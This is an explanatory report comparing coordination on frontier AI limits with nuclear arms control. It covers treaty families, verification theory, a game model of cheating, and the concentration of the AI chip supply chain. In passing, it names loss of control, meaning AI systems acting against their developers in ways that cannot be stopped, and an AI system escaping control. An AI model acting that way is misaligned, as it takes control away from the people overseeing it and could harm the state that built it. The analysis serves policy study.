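# Features That Make AI Harder or Easier to Coordinate on Than Nuclear Weapons

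## What is being compared: nuclear treaties and proposed limits on AI

In a restraint agreement, rival states agree to cap, pause or set conditions on the development of a technology. The best-known examples concern nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s the nuclear powers and almost every other state have signed treaties on who may have these weapons, how many the two largest powers may deploy, and whether anyone may test them. Since 2023 scientists, company heads and diplomats have asked whether states could do something similar for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The comparison is uneven because the nuclear treaties have half a century of practice behind them, while the limits on AI are mostly proposals.

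### How a state builds a bomb and a developer trains a model

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which split further nuclei. In a dense enough lump of the right material, the whole reaction takes about a millionth of a second. Very few materials will do this. Weapon builders use two, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which arms controllers call fissile material.

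Uranium and plutonium both have to be processed before they can be used in a weapon. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. To raise that share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it through a long series of centrifuges, each of which enriches it slightly. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapon designers want about 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside reactors as a by-product, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

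Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes getting weapon-usable material as the hardest step in building a nuclear bomb, and design and assembly as relatively simple. That is a large part of why inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which are also easier to monitor because they are fairly rare and give off radiation. Inspection is harder because civilian nuclear power uses much of the same equipment. For example, operators can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make bomb material instead.

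A frontier AI model starts as an enormous set of random numbers. Developers feed it data, mostly text broken into fragments called tokens, and have it predict each next token. An algorithm measures the error in the prediction and adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made it smaller. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this over trillions of tokens for weeks or months. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm reinforces whatever earned a good score. This long computation is called the training run. It produces the model weights, which are the final values of the numbers and fit in a file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

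So three things go in: data, algorithms, and compute, a word that covers both the computing work and the chips that do it. Compute is the easiest of the three to put a number on. A rule of thumb for the first, text-predicting stage is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Many proposals for limiting AI rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules would apply. The weakness of a fixed threshold is that researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same ability with fewer operations, so that ever more capable models would slip in under the line. Baker accordingly wants any threshold to come down as algorithms improve.

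Chips play roughly the same role in AI that enrichment and reprocessing play in a weapons programme. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the one fortunate similarity for anyone hoping to control both technologies is that each depends on a finite physical input that few actors command. The match is not exact, because fissile material ends up inside the bomb, so every further weapon needs more of it. Chips are more like the factory, since they remain after a training run and the weights no longer depend on the particular machines that produced them.

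### Three families of nuclear agreement

Baker sorts the nuclear treaties into three groups, and each has a rough counterpart among the rules that people have imagined for AI.

Non-proliferation treaties are meant to keep more states from getting nuclear weapons. The main one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and recognised five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised never to build a bomb. In return, the five agreed to work towards disarmament, and all members kept a right to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their promise through safeguards, which consist of declarations, accounting and inspections for nuclear material. Under an equivalent AI treaty, states that cannot yet train a frontier model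 would agree not to develop one, presumably in exchange for something.

Treaties on arsenals limit the states that are already ahead. Beginning in 1972, Washington and Moscow signed a series of treaties that limited the number or type of missiles, bombers and, later, deployed warheads. At first each side counted the other's weapons by satellite. Later treaties added detailed declarations and on-site inspections, carried out by the two countries' own inspectors rather than the IAEA. An AI agreement of this kind would limit what those already ahead may build, for instance by capping the size of any single training run or the number of chips in one place.

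A nuclear test ban prohibits a type of event. The first treaty, in 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space; two later US–Soviet treaties banned those above a certain energy; and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all of them. An international network of about 300 stations monitors for the acoustic waves and particles that explosions release. A large training run is also an event, so a rule that forbids such runs, or allows them only under certain conditions, resembles a test ban with an energy limit. Baker offers two illustrations without endorsing either. In one, an independent auditor would have to approve any run with high-risk characteristics, such as compute above a threshold, before it began. In the other, developers would have to stop training a model once it reached a set score on an objective benchmark of cyberattack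 skill.

A limit on training runs is only loosely comparable to a ban on nuclear tests. A test shows that a weapon works, but a state can have the weapon without testing it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design. Making a frontier model, however, always requires some kind of training run, so a rule on runs would restrict production itself, which makes it more like a ban on producing fissile material.

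The families of treaties also combine. The superpowers accepted caps on their own nuclear arsenals, while most other states went without nuclear weapons altogether. It is hard to picture an AI agreement that did only one of these, because a cap would gain little time if those in the lead stopped and newcomers did not.

### The nuclear record at the end of 2026

Nuclear agreements have been most successful at limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, now nine. By Baker's count, all but ten of the world's states have committed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and almost all of those that lacked them in 1968 joined the NPT and kept that commitment. Four states acquired them outside the treaty, which India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left.

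Arsenals have also shrunk a great deal, though the treaties deserve less of the credit than officials like to give them. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the world total fell some 83 percent, from a peak of about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. It notes that the overwhelming majority of the drop came in the 1990s. The Cold War was ending then, so it is difficult to say how much of the drop was due to the agreements and how much to the change in politics. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use is rising, and stood at about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's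 *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) expects the overall total to start rising in the coming years as dismantling slows and deployment speeds up.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the two largest nuclear powers, the United States and Russia, to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each (those on long-range missiles and bombers). It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to keep observing the limits informally, but the United States let the treaty expire without replying, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. No successor is close. The United States wants China in the next agreement, but China, whose stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, has never been party to a limit on strategic arms, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative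 notes. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. No negotiations had followed by the time the Arms Control Association published *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial that called the outcome "woefully insufficient".

The NPT is still in force but under strain. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and the latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes much of the impasse to a paragraph declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. US delegates insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that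 were under IAEA safeguards. Members still professed support for the treaty. The lack of an agreed document does not change any state's obligations, so the failure is better read as a sign of eroding trust than as a collapse of the treaty.

Nuclear testing is unusual because states have mostly refrained from it without a comprehensive ban in force. The 1996 treaty has never taken effect because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. This restraint may not last. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing,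 according to Lederer (2026) in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, though neither is known to have done so.

The large powers have thus kept for decades to a test ban that never entered into force, while the arsenal treaties, which had inspectors and exact numerical limits, have lapsed. The ban has probably held partly because these powers had tested so often by 1996 that they lost little by stopping.

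The nuclear record is therefore mixed, and a poor standard of success. An AI agreement that did as well as the NPT would still let five original holders keep the technology and fail to stop four more states from acquiring it. Whether that would be a good result depends on how much harm one extra holder could do, which may differ between AI and nuclear weapons.

### Where the analogy came from, and the case against it

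People compared AI with nuclear weapons before 2023, but the comparison became common in policy discussions that year. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months, as Klyman and Piliero recount, leading AI scientists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Of the two, only the IAEA is directly relevant to an agreement between rivals, because it checks whether states keep their promises to one another, while the commission licenses plants inside one country.

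The timing of the analogy was strange because nuclear arms control was already breaking down. McNamara (2024) notes this in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, along with a less comfortable use of the analogy. Leaders who speak of an AI arms race tend to mean that their own country must not lose it. Vladimir Putin, for example, has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear programme of the 1940s without calling for a treaty.

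McNamara asks in his subtitle whether the nuclear lessons are transferable or a "false equivalence". The critics he reports take the second view. They argue that governments facing something unfamiliar reach for a familiar case, and that lessons from the wrong case distract them from devising rules that fit. Some of these critics also doubt that AI threatens human survival at all. If they are right, the nuclear comparison exaggerates the danger. McNamara himself thinks the parallels have some value, but he stresses that they are limited because AI is easier for others to copy than a bomb and has uses throughout society.

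Klyman and Piliero go further, arguing that the differences outweigh the similarities. AI development is spread across many firms and countries, and in 2023 companies produced 51 notable models while governments produced two. No sharp line divides peaceful AI from harmful AI. Once a developer releases a model openly, almost nothing can stop it from spreading. They conclude that states should focus mainly on norms of behaviour, such as limits on AI in influence operations, and should also look for precedents in cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons.

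This is a serious argument against copying nuclear institutions wholesale, but a much weaker one against comparing the two technologies one feature at a time, as Klyman and Piliero do. Their article lists ten similarities and ten differences, but its conclusion depends on a handful of differences for which they can explain how each makes control harder, rather than on the count. This reasoning can work even if AI and nuclear weapons are not alike overall. It requires explaining why, for example, a scarce input made the spread of nuclear weapons easier to police, and then checking whether AI has an input that is scarce in the same way. If it does, that part of the nuclear experience applies to AI. If it doesn't, the comparison has still identified a specific difficulty.

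The method has weaknesses. Nuclear weapons are a single case in which scarce material, large plants and state-run programmes all occurred together. Nobody can test what would have happened if only one of these had been different, so claims about the effect of any one feature rest partly on reasoning about how it would affect coordination. A list of features based only on nuclear weapons would also leave out those that only AI has. The clearest example is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Nuclear arsenals carry a risk of accidents and mistaken launches, but warheads do not pursue aims of their own.

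## How a technology's features decide whether rivals can agree

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons feature by feature requires an account of how a technology's features make agreement easier or harder. Political scientists who study arms control have worked out much of this account, starting with inspection. States that promise to hold back want to know whether their rivals are doing the same, and this is much easier to check for some technologies than for others.

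### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control agreements are uncommon. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret doesn't fully explain this, since a state could prove its compliance by letting foreign inspectors in. An explanation also has to cover why states so rarely let them in.

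Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can keep rivals from agreeing because inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base and what else the army keeps there. A deal therefore has to meet two requirements at once, which they call transparency and security. The transparency requirement is that inspection reveal enough to catch a cheater. The security requirement is that it not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it learned to attack or out-arm its rival than keep the deal.

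In a model of arms control between two states, one may arm and the other watches. The transparency requirement sets a minimum for the probability that the watching state detects any arming in a given period, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If the minimum is below the maximum, any probability in between will support a deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

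The minimum monitoring an agreement needs rises with how quickly a state could arm and how much power it would gain. A limit of zero nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of one hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any. The maximum monitoring a state will accept depends on which other secrets inspectors would see. Sometimes spies and satellites can provide the minimum, and states can then sign without admitting inspectors.

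Whether rivals can agree depends heavily on which activity they choose to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, while weapons work is small and quick, could happen at many military bases, and looks much like testing ordinary explosives. Either ban would prevent a bomb, but inspectors would have to visit more places, and more sensitive ones, to verify a ban on weapons work.

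In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed no other secrets, however strong the temptation to cheat. This result depends on immediate detection. With enough access, the watching state would see arming as soon as it began and respond just as it would have without a deal, so the cheater would gain nothing from having signed.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries. Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad limits on arms would have required, because they might have exposed its military weaknesses. States still agreed to limit battleships, because spies could watch the shipyards. During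 the Cold War, most US–Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

These three arms races were important cases, accounting for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off explains a substantial portion of the failures.

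### Distinguishability and integration

Coe and Vaynman say fairly little about which technologies make the trade-off severe. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) take up that question in *Dual Use Deception*. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so calling one "dual-use" explains very little. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose two properties that vary a good deal between technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four things: whether the military version looks different, whether engineers develop it differently, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how long it would take to convert the civilian version to military use. A battleship is easy to distinguish on all four counts, but a small drone is hard to distinguish.

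Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. A technology tends to be more integrated when it has many uses and each additional unit is cheap. The more integrated it is, the more an inspection can reveal. An inspector in a drone factory may find weaknesses in every other drone the country flies, as well as trade secrets that a foreign competitor could use. A widely used technology also tends to be near other equipment that the owner wants to hide.

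Inspectors therefore need to see more when distinguishability is low, and each inspection does more damage to the inspected state when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe tested these predictions on 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some of the technologies changed character over time, so the data set contains 29 episodes.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
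| **Narrow use** | Best prospects. 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology and early rockets |
| **Wide use** | Modest prospects, with satellites and spies or restricted inspection. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Worst prospects, the "dead zone". 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953, motor vehicles |

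States reached agreements in both episodes of the first group. In the dead zone they reached only one, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance. The two middle groups contain many agreements, and their form mostly fits the theory. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction by its guns and armour. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspectors to count tanks and aircraft, but limited when and where they could go.

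Technologies that moved from one group to another are better evidence than the totals. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Washington dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides signed limits.

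Space technology became harder to agree on as it developed. Early satellites had few uses, and US intelligence was confident it could recognise an orbiting bomb, so the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit did not require inspections. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair it or to wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but could find no good way to prove it was harmless.

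The contrast is sharpest in June 1979, when the superpowers signed a second treaty on missiles while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress. Politics alone does not easily explain why the same two governments, with the same suspicions of each other, could agree on one technology but not the other.

Even here, the causes of the breakthrough on missiles are not entirely clear. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better monitoring from outside, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress that the rockets had become easier to tell apart, citing a 1971 US intelligence estimate. On either account, a deal became possible once neither side needed to send inspectors.

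Vaynman and Volpe score 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. That is probably too generous. They count motor vehicles as strong support but list no negotiations over them, so states may never have wanted a limit. A more serious problem is that they score chemical technology and modern biotechnology identically, as hard to distinguish, narrow in military use and wide in civilian use. Yet chemical technology appears in the middle group, where states managed an agreement with intrusive inspections, and biotechnology appears in the dead zone. The scores alone cannot explain the difference. This matters for AI because it leaves open how far wide civilian use by itself rules out inspection.

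Nuclear technology is narrow in use, but its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. It fails all four tests of distinguishability, even though inspectors have done well with it. The same plants can serve reactors and bombs, the route to a weapon is the same as that to civilian power until the final stage, a weapons programme can pass for a peaceful one, and a state with a stock of fissile material can quickly convert it to weapons use. In 1957 the CIA judged that a country with fairly large reactors and processing plants would need relatively little extra investment to start a weapons programme.

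Nuclear inspection became acceptable because the technology has so few uses. Armed forces use it mainly for deterrence, and economies use it mainly for electricity, often at isolated sites. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns a lot about a country's capacity to build a bomb but almost nothing about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but their worry was limited to nuclear technology. They also saw an advantage in inspection, since it would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

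The nuclear case therefore suggests that states can agree to limit a technology even when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, as long as close inspection does them little harm. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that work on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could be an exception because it would look different from most civilian AI and would not yet be in use.

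### When cheating pays

Catching a cheater deters cheating only if the cheater then loses more than it gained. To see when this happens, suppose two rivals in a simple repeated game have agreed to hold back. In each period, a state that keeps the agreement receives a payoff R. A state that cheats in secret receives a higher payoff, T, for L periods, until its rival finds out. The agreement then collapses, both sides race, and each receives P per period from then on. P is lower than R, so both would prefer lasting restraint to a lasting race.

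States usually care more about the near future than about the distant one. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, captures this: a payoff one period away counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement for ever is then worth

R / (1 − δ)

and cheating is worth

[T × (1 − δ^L) + P × δ^L] / (1 − δ).

Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

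δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The left side shrinks as L grows, so slower detection makes restraint harder to sustain. The right side is the extra gain from cheating divided by the cheater's loss once the race begins.

If δ = 0.9, R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, the agreement can tolerate six periods of undetected cheating but not seven. If the payoff from cheating rises to T = 9, the right side becomes 0.75 and the agreement can tolerate only two periods. If T stays at 5 but a race becomes much worse for everyone, with P = −3, the right side falls to 0.25 and the agreement can tolerate thirteen. With both changes, the right side is 0.5 and the agreement can again tolerate six.

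These payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But we can use the game to see which term a feature of the technology affects, and whether it raises or lowers that term.

L is shorter when a forbidden activity needs a scarce ingredient or a large plant, because rivals then have few places to watch. It is longer when the activity looks like a permitted one.

Strategic and commercial gains raise T. A secret bomb programme brings in no revenue, but a developer could sell a more capable AI model or use it to speed up its own research. Commercial value also raises P, because companies that race still end up with products to sell. A higher P also weakens the agreement, because a cheater has less to fear from the race that follows. With T at 5, raising P from 1 to 2 cuts the tolerance from six periods to three.

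A shared danger lowers P, the payoff to each side when both race. If a race could end in a disaster that harms both sides, each has more to lose if the agreement collapses. The danger may also lower T, the payoff from cheating while the other side complies, since a secret programme could go wrong just as an open one could. But the danger only helps rivals agree if governments believe in it, because they act on the payoffs they expect.

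Integration affects R. If inspections expose secrets worth 1 per period to each side, R falls from 3 to 2. With T and P unchanged, the agreement tolerates two periods of undetected cheating instead of six. Inspectors therefore have to find violations three times as fast to make up for the secrets they expose, which is another form of the trade-off between transparency and security.

Real inspectors do not find every violation after a fixed delay. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on why groups fail to cooperate, proves a condition for the case in which they have the same chance, ψ, of catching a cheater in each period. Written with the symbols used here, restraint holds if

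(1 − δ)(T − R) ≤ δ × ψ × (R − P).

With the original numbers, an 11 percent chance of detection per period is enough to deter cheating. Raising T to 9 increases the required chance to 33 percent, and lowering P to −3 reduces it to about 4 percent. Inspection that is far from perfect can therefore still deter cheating, as long as the two sides keep dealing with each other for a long time.

### What the game leaves out

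That proviso is the weakest point. The game assumes that a state that discovers cheating can still start racing and impose the payoff P on the cheater. This threat fails if the cheater has already won. Suppose a secret programme would take four periods to give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate its rivals and keep them from catching up. With the original numbers, the agreement can withstand six periods of cheating, but a rival that discovers the programme in the fifth is too late to stop it. However patient the two sides are, discovery and response must both come before the lead becomes decisive.

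Inspection can help by catching a cheater while its lead is still small. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues on these grounds that verification would probably make an AI agreement more stable.

The time available also changes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so a secret programme could reach the level at which both had stopped faster and faster. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause, but fewer than 6 after two years. The agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months. These figures depend on assumed inputs, but an analysis that treats L as fixed would miss the problem entirely.

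The game also has only two players, who never mistake innocent behaviour for cheating. With more players, an outsider could overtake two rivals who both keep their word. A false alarm could end an agreement that everyone was honouring. If T were no higher than R, neither side would want to cheat, and each would only need reassurance that the other would keep its word. Dasdan points out that researchers disagree about whether AI development is that kind of problem.

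Explanations based on a technology's features also leave out politics. Vaynman argues that rivals often reach agreements when upheaval in one country makes the other less sure of its intentions. In 1987, for example, Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders wanted to cooperate. That December, the two countries signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, with extensive inspections. Nobody could have predicted that timing from the missiles' features. Vaynman suggests that the advisers' doubts probably helped bring about the treaty, because they made cooperation worth trying under close monitoring.

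### Two broader lists of factors

Other researchers have drawn up longer lists of features, including some that the game omits. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control since ancient times in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They published a shorter version, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, in 2023. They argue that success depends on whether states want a limit (desirability) and whether they can keep one (feasibility).

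Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and the risk of destabilising international politics. Military value usually matters more. States have largely given up poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them.

Whether an arms control agreement is feasible depends on four things. First, states need to be clear about what they have banned. Before the First World War, they outlawed gas released from projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the ban didn't cover. Second, states must be able to comply. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities, but this restraint broke down after German aircraft hit central London by mistake in 1940. Third, states need some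 way to verify what others are doing, though not necessarily through formal inspections. Fourth, an agreement has a better chance if it needs fewer states. Lamberth and Scharre think the US–Soviet missile treaties lasted despite their complicated rules partly because only two parties had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime.

Several of these factors fit the game easily, since military value is part of T and verification determines L. Clarity and the number of states are useful additions, and both look difficult for AI. As CNAS observes, a pledge of "no AI" would be about as workable as a pledge of "no industrialization" in the nineteenth century. But the framework deals with military uses, and a cap on the largest training runs would be a much narrower target. Horribleness is also a poor substitute for shared danger, because a cruel weapon mainly hurts its victims, while an AI system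 that escaped control could hurt the state that built it.

The second list is a table in Dasdan's paper, which he revised in November 2026. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions. The nuclear and AI columns are roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Convergence of military and economic motives | Mainly military, with a civilian power sector | Both at once |
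| Separating military from civilian use | Limited; enrichment partly observable | Inseparable |
| Verification | Observable materials | Software hard to observe; large-scale compute partly observable |
| Effect on reputation | Mixed stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and deployment |
| Time available | Decades before a comprehensive treaty | Possibly shorter |

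Dasdan concludes that AI is worse placed for coordination on most of the eight features. He presents the entries as his own qualitative assessment, not a measured ranking, so they are one informed person's opinion. The last row is the least reliable, because the nuclear entry records how long the treaties actually took, while the AI entry is a guess about a period that has not ended.

Counting the rows would be misleading even if every entry were right. The first three largely record the same fact, that AI is valuable to both armies and companies, which could have been combined into one row or divided into more. The barrier Dasdan ranks highest is that a state could not restrict military AI without also restricting its economy. But the table has no row for shared danger, which he discusses elsewhere as a reason all sides might prefer mutual restraint. In the repeated game, a sufficiently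 dangerous race was enough by itself to offset an increase in the payoff for cheating from 5 to 9.

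## Scarce inputs: fissile material and AI chips

Scarcity helps rivals police an agreement only if they can count the scarce input. International inspectors have counted fissile material for about sixty years. Nobody keeps a comparable count of AI chips, although very few companies can make the advanced ones.

### Counting plutonium and uranium

Enriching uranium is difficult and expensive because its isotopes have very similar chemical and physical properties, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Plutonium is easier to separate from the uranium around it because it is a different element, but workers need heavy shielding to handle the radioactive spent fuel.

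The IAEA counts nuclear material in significant quantities. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material with which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). The uranium as a whole weighs more, about 28 kg at 90 percent enrichment and 125 kg at 20 percent. For uranium below 20 percent, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in an explosive.

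The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3–12 months |

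These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary plants and finished the other parts of the bomb. They help determine how often inspectors visit.

Experts disagree about how much fissile material is enough for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA figure. Critics writing for NPEC, a non-proliferation research group, want the IAEA to divide its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight. If they are right, a state could divert enough for a bomb while staying below the agency's threshold. But Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections. The agency is chronically short of money, so its figures partly reflect what it can afford. Still, the amount of plutonium a bomb needs does not shrink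 every year, so inspectors can use the same unit for decades.

### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia, an American company, designs most advanced AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives it more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, based on figures from 2021 to 2023. Nvidia sends its designs to a contract manufacturer, known as a foundry, which makes the chips.

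The foundry uses light to print the circuits onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, in a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Most foundry work happens at one company too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC's share of the whole foundry market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

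A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside it. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts their rounded shares of second-quarter revenue at 50 percent for SK hynix and 33 percent for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18 percent for the American company Micron. In the last step, packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and the memory on a common base with very dense wiring. TSMC also does much of this work.

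Manufacturers cannot quickly expand the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a kind of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Worldwide DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but the amount of memory shipped grew only about 4 percent, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the research firm Counterpoint. Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories to start production only in 2028.

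China has companies at several of these steps. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC runs foundries and CXMT makes memory. SMIC had 5.4 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, just behind Samsung's 5.9 percent, and its revenue grew 20 percent in three months (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026). CXMT's share of DRAM revenue fell from 10 to 9 percent in the third quarter. Both market shares include chips for phones and household goods, so they show that China's chip industry is large but not how many advanced AI chips it can make.

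China's hardest gap to close is in lithography, because ASML is barred from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines there. SMIC compensates by exposing the same layer several times with older machines. Sastry and colleagues report that such substitutes might produce high-end chips, but significantly less efficiently.

Baker finds that the AI chip supply chain is much more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many countries have uranium mines, processing equipment or nuclear facilities, whereas a few companies carry out several essential steps in making a chip. Based on this feature alone, AI should be easier to control than nuclear weapons.

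### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues make the best-known case for regulating AI through its chips. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain, and that no other input to AI has all four properties.

Compute is detectable because large training runs need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to let others use it, which no one can do with an algorithm that thousands of people have downloaded. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.

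Sastry and colleagues rate the main inputs, and the finished model, as follows.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | High | High | High | High |
| **Data** | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Algorithms** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Talent** | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| **Trained model** | Low | Medium | Low | High |

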